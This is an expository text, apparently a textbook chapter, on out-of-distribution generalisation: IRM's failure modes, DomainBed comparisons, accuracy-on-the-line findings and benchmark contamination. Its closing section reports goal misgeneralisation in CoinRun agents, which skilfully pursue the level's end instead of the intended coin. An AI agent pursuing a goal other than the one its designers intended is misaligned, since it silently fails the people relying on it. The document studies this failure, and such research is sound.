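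To find the relaxation's solutions, let $a=1-2\times(\text{digit error})$ and $b_e=1-2\times(\text{colour error})$. The derivative is zero in environment $e$ when

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2ab_e=w_1a+w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting the equations for two environments gives $w_2(2w_1a-1)=0$. If $w_2=0$, the solutions are the zero predictor and the digit predictor $aX_1$. Otherwise

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

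These extra solutions exist when $a^2>\tfrac12$, which happens when the digit error is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. In the original version of the two-bit example, the digit error is 25%, so the relaxation yields the digit predictor. With a digit error of 10%, $a$ is 0.8, so the extra solutions exist.

Comparing the bad predictor's outputs with the average labels shows what the relaxation overlooks.

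| Input | Output | Average label, training 1 | Average label, training 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour both +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Digit +1, colour −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. Multiplying both outputs by the same number reduces one error and increases the other, and in each environment the two effects cancel exactly. Full IRM excludes the predictor because it allows the classifier to adjust the two outputs separately, which can reduce both errors.

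Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. The condition on the derivative is linear in the colour's error rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at every rate. Additional environments affect the result only through the training loss, which is lower for the bad predictor until the colour's average error rate reaches about 29%. Strengthening the penalty makes matters worse here, because it gradually moves the solution from ERM's predictor towards the relaxation's. The same problem occurs with logistic loss when the digit error is below 7.7%.

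The harm affects only the predictor's confidence. If all three predictors had to answer +1 or −1, they would follow the digit and be wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Neural networks trained on Colored MNIST with these error rates also failed less severely than the theory suggests. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately, as in the two-bit problem.

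Testing in a single environment can also understate a predictor's risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches the causal models that fit an assumed causal graph and the training distributions for the one that gives an IRM predictor its highest risk. This risk was much higher than earlier experiments had reported for a single held-out environment.

### Invariance in finite samples

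Even a truly invariant predictor usually fails the exact constraint in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues take three environments with a digit error of 25% and colour errors of 10%, 20% and 30%. Both full IRM and the relaxation find the digit predictor in this setting. They then change the error rates slightly to imitate sampling noise, so that the digit errors become 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. Deviations of half a percentage point are typical with about 7,500 examples per environment.

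The best weight on the digit is now 0.51 in the first environment and 0.49 in the second. No single weight is optimal in all three environments, so the relaxation returns the zero predictor. The noise has little effect on IRMv1 at moderate penalties, but IRMv1 switches abruptly to the zero predictor when the penalty is large enough.

The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to discourage the use of colour but not so strong that it responds to sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing the penalty at a suitable rate as the sample grows may work. They also propose requiring the classifier to be only nearly optimal in each environment, but leave open how to implement this for full IRM.

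### A nonlinear representation that only looks invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would also remove a degree of freedom from nonlinear representations, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. They use the same Gaussian model as before, but the input can now be any function of the hidden features from which one can recover them. They construct a predictor in three steps:

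1. Draw a ball around each mean of the environmental features in the training environments, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples from that environment.
2. Let the representation return only the stable features inside the balls, and all the features outside them.
3. On top of this representation, use the weights that ERM would give to each feature.

Inside the balls, this is the best predictor from the stable features. Outside, it is ERM's predictor. For a ball-size parameter $\epsilon>1$, the share of training examples on which it behaves like ERM is at most

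$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right).$$

With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon=1.5$, this share is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRMv1 penalty depends on the square of the share, so it is even smaller, and no one could distinguish the construction from a truly invariant predictor using a realistic training set.

A new environment whose mean lies far enough from all the training means produces almost no examples inside the balls. With ten training environments and $\delta=3$, if the distance is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$, the predictor behaves like ERM on more than 99.9% of the test examples. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and ERM's weights suited every training environment, the test error is above 97%.

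This does not contradict Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the constraint holds exactly and the construction violates it by a tiny amount. But any practical method tolerates small violations, so it can accept this predictor.

The result proves that such a representation exists, but does not show that gradient descent would produce it. A network that has learned to ignore backgrounds in its training pictures may well ignore them elsewhere. If so, the reason is some property of networks or their training that is not part of IRM's objective. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them.

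Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would disappear if the training environments covered all the possibilities, but then ERM or distributionally robust optimisation should do just as well.

### Stronger forms of invariance

One response to these failures, taken by Toyota and Fukumizu, is to require the whole distribution of the label given the features, not just its average, to be the same in every environment. This does not help in Kamath and colleagues' example with two competing inputs, because the distribution of the label given either input is already the same in every environment.

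Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in all environments solves that example. The risk is then equal across environments, and $X_2$ is excluded because its own distribution changes. But Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict, since no representation can satisfy it if label frequencies differ between environments.

VREx, another method, penalises differences in risk between training environments. It would correct the two-bit failure because the relaxation's predictor has unequal training losses, 0.15 and 0.17, and the digit predictor has the lowest loss among predictors of the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ with equal losses in both environments. However, Vuong and colleagues point out that if some environments are noisier than others, equalising the risks can make the predictor worse in some of them.

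None of these requirements makes up for having too few training environments. In the example with $U$ and $V$, the misleading combination has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so it has the same risk in both and meets every requirement. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their linear and nonlinear negative results extend to VREx and similar methods.

### More environments, or better use of them

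If IRM fails because there are too few environments, other algorithms may need fewer. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) proposes two for the Gaussian model. The first, ISR-Mean, compares the average features of each class across environments and removes the directions in which they differ. It still needs a number of environments proportional to the number of environmental features. The second, ISR-Cov, compares the features' covariances instead and needs only a constant number of environments.

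ISR-Cov can do this only if the covariances differ between environments. In the example with $U$ and $V$ they are the same, and no algorithm could tell from the two training environments that the combination is unreliable. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the approach to regression, where it is enough to have one more environment than environmental features.

In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a variant of the Gaussian model in which both ERM and IRM fail unless the number of environments grows at least in proportion to the number of environmental features. Their algorithm repeatedly matches the features' distributions across environments, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of environmental features. These results answer the objection about the number of environments for particular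 linear models, but not the nonlinear objection.

For the linear relaxation, the variety of training environments matters more than their number. Adding an environment where the colour is wrong 60% of the time would raise the average colour error in the two-bit failure to 35%, and the relaxation would then select the digit. Yoshida and Slavakis propose imitating variety by extrapolating the penalty, but this would not make the relaxation select the digit. The bad predictor has zero IRMv1 penalty at every colour error rate, and their modified penalty, with weights of 2 and −1, is also lower for the bad predictor (about 0.13) than for the digit predictor (0.23).

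Adding environments can also eliminate features that predict the label reliably in most environments but not all. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) observes that each additional environment can only shrink the set of features that are invariant across all of them. If one training environment in the two-bit example had a different digit error, full IRM would keep no informative features.

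### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues define success as finding a predictor that is optimal in every environment, and they identify two conditions that any successful method must meet. The predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must retain all the information that the input contains about the stable features. They prove that a representation allows a successful classifier if and only if it meets the second condition.

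If the training environments cover all values of the stable features, optimality in training becomes sufficient when one of three further conditions holds:

- The representation returns the same output whenever the stable features are the same.
- The training environments together contain every combination of stable and environmental features.
- The predictor is also optimal on data altered by every transformation that leaves the stable features unchanged.

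Nobody can verify these conditions with few training environments, so Vuong and colleagues recommend treating them as goals that make success more likely, while taking care not to violate the necessary conditions in pursuing them. For example, one can combine IRM with an information bottleneck, which penalises how much the representation retains about the input, but they argue that this penalty can discard stable features. On PACS, with sketches as the test environment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1%.

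Vuong and colleagues' analysis explains how a method can fail by discarding too much, but it doesn't cover the trade-off IRM was designed for. They assume that the stable features contain all the input's information about the label. This holds for the cow example if shape always identifies the animal. It doesn't hold in the two-bit example, where the colour gives information about the label that the digit doesn't in both training environments. The optimal predictors for the two environments differ, so no predictor is optimal in both, and the first necessary condition can't be met. IRM's digit predictor has lower training accuracy by design, which already counts as failure under their definition.

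## Measuring out-of-distribution risk in experiments

Researchers cannot check most of the assumptions behind these guarantees in advance, so they also measure out-of-distribution error directly. They usually withhold one environment, train the model on the others and count its errors in the withheld one. They use the withheld environment only for testing, unlike the held-out environments described earlier, which helped to train the model.

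### What a held-out environment estimates

The error rate in a held-out environment $e$ estimates $R^e(f)$, the risk in that environment. With 6,000 independent test pictures and an error near 60%, the estimate is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Differences between environments can be much larger. Terra Incognita, a benchmark made from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, has four locations. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published ERM accuracies of 49.8%, 42.1%, 56.9% and 35.7% at these locations. Someone who tested only at the third location would expect an error of 43%, but the error at the fourth was 64%.

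A good result in one environment doesn't limit the maximum risk either, as the colour rule in the two-bit example shows. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that networks trained on Colored MNIST with the baseline algorithms were accurate in held-out environments where colour usually matched the label, but did badly in the one where that relationship was reversed.

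Any conclusion about untested environments requires an assumption about how the tested ones arose. Suppose they are $k$ independent draws from a meta-distribution, and call an environment "bad" if the predictor's risk there exceeds a level fixed beforehand. If a share $b$ of environments is bad, the chance that all $k$ tested ones are good is $(1-b)^k$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad environments after $k$ good results:

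$$b=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Environments tested, all good | Upper bound on the share of bad ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A predictor that fails in half of all environments can therefore still produce four good results. The maximum risk has no such bound for any $k$, because a single untested environment can determine it.

The calculation applies to one predictor chosen before the test. If a builder tries 20 predictors on the same environments and keeps one that does well in all of them, the 5% chance of error has to cover all 20. The bound then rises to almost 10% with 59 environments.

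Most benchmarks provide much weaker evidence than 59 environments would. With four environments, the usual procedure trains four networks, each on three environments, and tests each network in the one left out. Each network is therefore tested in only one environment ($k=1$), and averaging the four results does not change this. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) criticises this practice and recommends testing algorithms in several environments. The environments, such as the four styles in PACS, are also rarely random draws.

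### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation but used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms under the same conditions, using a test suite they called DomainBed.

Four of the nine algorithms were ERM, IRM, Group DRO and MLDG. Another, Mixup, trains on blends of examples from different environments. The other four (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) try to make the distribution of features the same in every environment. The suite had seven image datasets, which were coloured and rotated versions of MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, and two other collections of objects in various styles, Office-Home and DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test environment. They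 repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Validation data from the training environments.** Set aside a fifth of the examples from each training environment and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
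- **A left-out training environment.** Leave out each training environment in turn, keep the settings with the best average accuracy on the one left out, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that training and test environments come from one meta-distribution.
- **Validation data from the test environment**, known as oracle selection. Keep the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled test examples.

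The table gives the accuracy in held-out environments, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Algorithm | Training validation data | Left-out training environment | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
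| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by as much as one percentage point under any of the three rules. With the first rule, ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets, reaching 85.7% on PACS, for example, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They attribute this mainly to a larger network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images, and careful tuning.

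Other algorithms might gain from the same improvements, so the ERM results do not refute the earlier studies. But they show how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. MLDG beat pooled training on PACS by 2.8 points in the original experiments with the older AlexNet, but in DomainBed, with the first selection rule, it was 0.9 points behind ERM.

### Choosing settings without test data

The settings in these experiments, such as the penalty weight in IRMv1, are design variables of the bilevel problem. As explained there, validation data from the training environments estimate $R^{\text{train}}$, not the test risk. IRM's penalty lowers training accuracy by design, so choosing settings by that accuracy puts IRM at a disadvantage by favouring those in which the penalty has little effect.

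The results on Colored MNIST fit this explanation. With models selected on training validation data, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three held-out environments and ERM averaged 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM's 20 candidates therefore included much better predictors, but selection on training validation data missed them.

IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table comes entirely from this dataset. On the five collections of photographs and drawings, IRM averages 63.2% and ERM 65.3% with oracle selection.

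Oracle selection uses test data, so it is not domain generalisation, and even a few test labels can make the task easy. Suppose a builder in the two-bit example has both the colour rule and the digit rule, and picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on ten labelled test examples. In the reversed environment, the builder picks the digit rule more than 99.9% of the time without using any principle of invariance.

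Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection to show how much a better selection method could help, but they do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They limit it to 20 evaluations on the test data per algorithm, with no early stopping. They also argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

Leaving out a training environment gave lower accuracy than the first rule, even though it looks like a better match for the problem. ERM's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, and about four fifths of that drop came from Colored MNIST. On the five collections of photographs and drawings, the drop was only about one point. One disadvantage of this rule is that it scores each combination of settings on networks trained with one environment fewer than the final model.

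### Comparisons since DomainBed

Some later algorithms have done better than ERM. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) calculates how much the gradient of the loss varies between examples in each training environment, and penalises differences in this variance between environments. Multiplying a loss by a constant also multiplies its gradients, so the penalty tends to equalise the risks as well, much as VREx does. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr was the only method to beat ERM on all five of DomainBed's collections of photographs and drawings.

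More recent results on PACS appear in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. The table below shows some of them, along with each method's lowest accuracy across the four styles.

| Method | Average | Lowest of the four styles |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 76.0% (cartoons) |
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% (sketches) |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 78.4% (cartoons) |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 80.7% (cartoons) |
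| DynMoE | 85.2% | 71.7% (sketches) |
| GMoE | 87.3% | 76.7% (sketches) |

GMoE and DynMoE divide the work among several subnetworks, called experts. GMoE has the best average, but SAGM has the best result on its hardest style. DynMoE beats ERM by 1.4 points on average but is 4.3 points worse on its hardest style. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on whether we use the mean risk or the maximum risk, as in the two-bit example.

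Differences between studies are as large as many of these gains. ERM's average of 83.8% here is 1.9 points below its result on PACS in DomainBed, while Fishr's lead over ERM is 1.7 points. These differences can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the published benchmark results for Terra Incognita, CORAL beats ERM by 47.6% to 46.1%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reports 41.6% for CORAL and 49.0% for ERM after rerunning both.

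The largest recent comparison here covers models that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods at recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging the sentiment of speech. They chose all settings with validation data from the training environments. They describe the specialised methods' gains over ERM as marginal and found that no method was best throughout. MBCD was best at recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, but came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

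Their detailed results are more favourable to the specialised methods than this summary. In ten comparisons with several training environments, three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than ERM every time. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 point on sentiment to 8.3 points on motor faults. A builder who had chosen MOOSA in advance would have done better on these tasks than with ERM.

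Dong and colleagues also trained an oracle model on data from each test environment. Its error is a rough estimate of the lowest attainable risk, so comparing it with ERM's error estimates ERM's regret.

| Test environment | ERM accuracy | Oracle accuracy | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kitchen, video and sound | 57.5% | 60.2% | 2.8 points |
| First motor condition | 42.3% | 99.8% | 57.6 points |

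ERM's accuracy is low in both environments, but for different reasons. The kitchen is hard even for a model trained there, whereas a model trained on data from the operating condition it is tested in recognises the motor faults easily.

Benchmarks with deliberate shortcuts do not rank methods consistently either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one such benchmark can perform poorly on another, and concluded that some of the benchmarks do not meaningfully measure robustness to shortcuts.

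### Accuracy on the line

ERM did well in DomainBed because of improvements that also help in ordinary i.i.d. learning. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a regularity that helps to explain this. They trained many kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution and on data from a new environment. For many pairs of environments, the results lie close to a straight line:

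$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in the new environment})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in training})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Change of environment | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the new test set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
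| Satellite pictures from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps at new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps at new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually still lose accuracy in the new environment, so the shift term remains, but where the fit is close, accuracy in the training environment predicts it well. Bounds based on the distance between distributions allow far more scatter. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that changing the settings, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it. Where such a line holds and slopes upwards, choosing settings by accuracy in the training environment also selects the best model for the new one.

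The line does not hold everywhere. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy in training had test accuracies from about 50% to 95%. With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing.

Training and test accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In the two-bit example, a predictor that follows the colour with probability $q$ and the digit otherwise has accuracy $0.75+0.10q$ on the pooled training environments and $0.75-0.65q$ in the reversed test environment. As $q$ increases, test accuracy therefore falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in training.

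Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse relations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in several real datasets. They point out that studies that choose models by training accuracy will then miss the models that perform best out of distribution, and so cannot discover the inverse relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause. Wrong labels in the data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on the test error of linear classifiers under these conditions and show the effect on real data.

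### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight lines come from flawed benchmarks, and are not evidence that features which help in training and hurt elsewhere are rare in practice. They derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals that a model relies on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line therefore fails to test for this reliance, which was its purpose, and most of the leading datasets they examined show the line.

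Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Its score may still be high if the test images come from another hospital where treated patients also have tubes.

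This argument explains why ERM is hard to beat on these benchmarks, since a method that discards unstable features gains nothing if relying on them does no harm in the test environment. But it does not show that harmful features are common in practice. A straight line for camera traps is good evidence about moving a wildlife classifier to similar new locations, but weak evidence about a hospital where a shortcut fails. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building better tests by looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that changed the relevant correlations.

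Averages over a test environment can hide such failures too. Suppose that for each extra point of training accuracy, models gain one point on four fifths of the test examples and lose two points on the rest. They still gain 0.4 points overall, so the correlation is positive.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to select a subset of a given size on which training accuracy and test accuracy had the lowest correlation. They used one set of models to select the subset and a different set to measure the correlation.

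| Test data | Correlation on all examples | Correlation on the subset | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 of 6,122 |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 of 71,433 |

Animals in the camera-trap subset were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining pictures looked more like the training data. Randomly chosen subsets had strong positive correlations. The most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. On PACS, only about 6% of the test pictures formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

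The search was designed to find negative correlations, so its success is little evidence of how often they would occur in groups defined in advance. The final measurement used separate models, which shows that the pattern is not specific to the models used in the search, but it used the same examples. The chest X-ray result is still hard to dismiss, because the subset contains more than three quarters of the test data.

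If training accuracy is an unreliable guide, researchers can try to predict a model's test accuracy from unlabelled test inputs, for example from how confident the model is on them. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares such methods. Most worked well on artificially distorted test pictures but generally failed on natural changes of environment.

### Test environments in the pretraining data

Most of these experiments start from a network already trained on a large collection of pictures, and then adjust it to the training environments. The pretraining data are also training data, so an environment held out of the second stage may have appeared in the first. If the pretraining pictures included sketches, for example, testing on sketches does not measure risk in a new environment.

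Average accuracy can overstate how well a model handles new styles if its pretraining data contained some of the test styles. Suppose a model averages 87% over four test styles, three of which were in its pretraining data. If it averages 92% on those three, its accuracy on the fourth is only 72%.

The problem is greater for models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the web, because the environments in such a collection are hard to list. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distances between environments in standard benchmarks and found that they are not well separated. CLIP also does well on these benchmarks without further training. The paper concludes that they are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data contained the test pictures. Its harder test fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and evaluates it on a broader range of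 environments, with different classes as well as different styles. This makes the shift larger but does not guarantee that CLIP had never seen similar pictures.

Training from scratch would prevent pretraining from leaking information about the test data, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* notes that datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small for this. It recommends networks pretrained without labels, because they leak less. Another partial control is to report accuracy separately for test images that the pretrained model already recognises before fine-tuning and for those it does not. Accuracy on the unrecognised images is a better measure of what fine-tuning achieved.

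Contamination does not necessarily matter to someone who only wants to use the model. If a hospital's scans resemble data the model has already seen, the model's low error on those scans is real. But its error may be higher in an environment that the pretraining data did not cover.

### When an agent is skilful but pursues the wrong goal

For an agent, whether a failure shows up at all can depend on the choice of loss. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agents earned their reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the training levels. When tested in levels with the coin elsewhere, they still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of **goal misgeneralisation**,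 in which an agent's skills carry over to a new environment but the intended goal does not.

We could measure risk with either of two losses. The "end loss" is 1 if the agent fails to reach the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The "coin loss" is 1 if the agent fails to get the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is at the end, so the two losses are equal on every run and each agent's risk is the same under both. The losses can differ only when the coin is somewhere else. The invented figures below compare two agents in such levels.

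| | Reaches the end | Gets the coin | Risk, end loss | Risk, coin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful agent that runs to the end | 95% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Clumsy agent that often falls | 30% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The skilful agent appears to have generalised almost perfectly under the end loss. Out-of-distribution risk reflects its failure only if the loss depends on the coin and the environment set includes levels where the coin is not at the end. Even then, both agents have the same risk under the coin loss. Distinguishing a wrong goal from a lack of skill also requires a measure such as how often the agent completes the level.

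"Get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training rewards equally well, so the rewards do not determine which loss is right. This is the earlier argument about two worlds with identical training data, applied to goals instead of labels. Someone has to specify that the goal is the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels then makes the rewards for the two goals differ. The earlier regret guarantee for the mouse and the cheese also depends on training levels like these.
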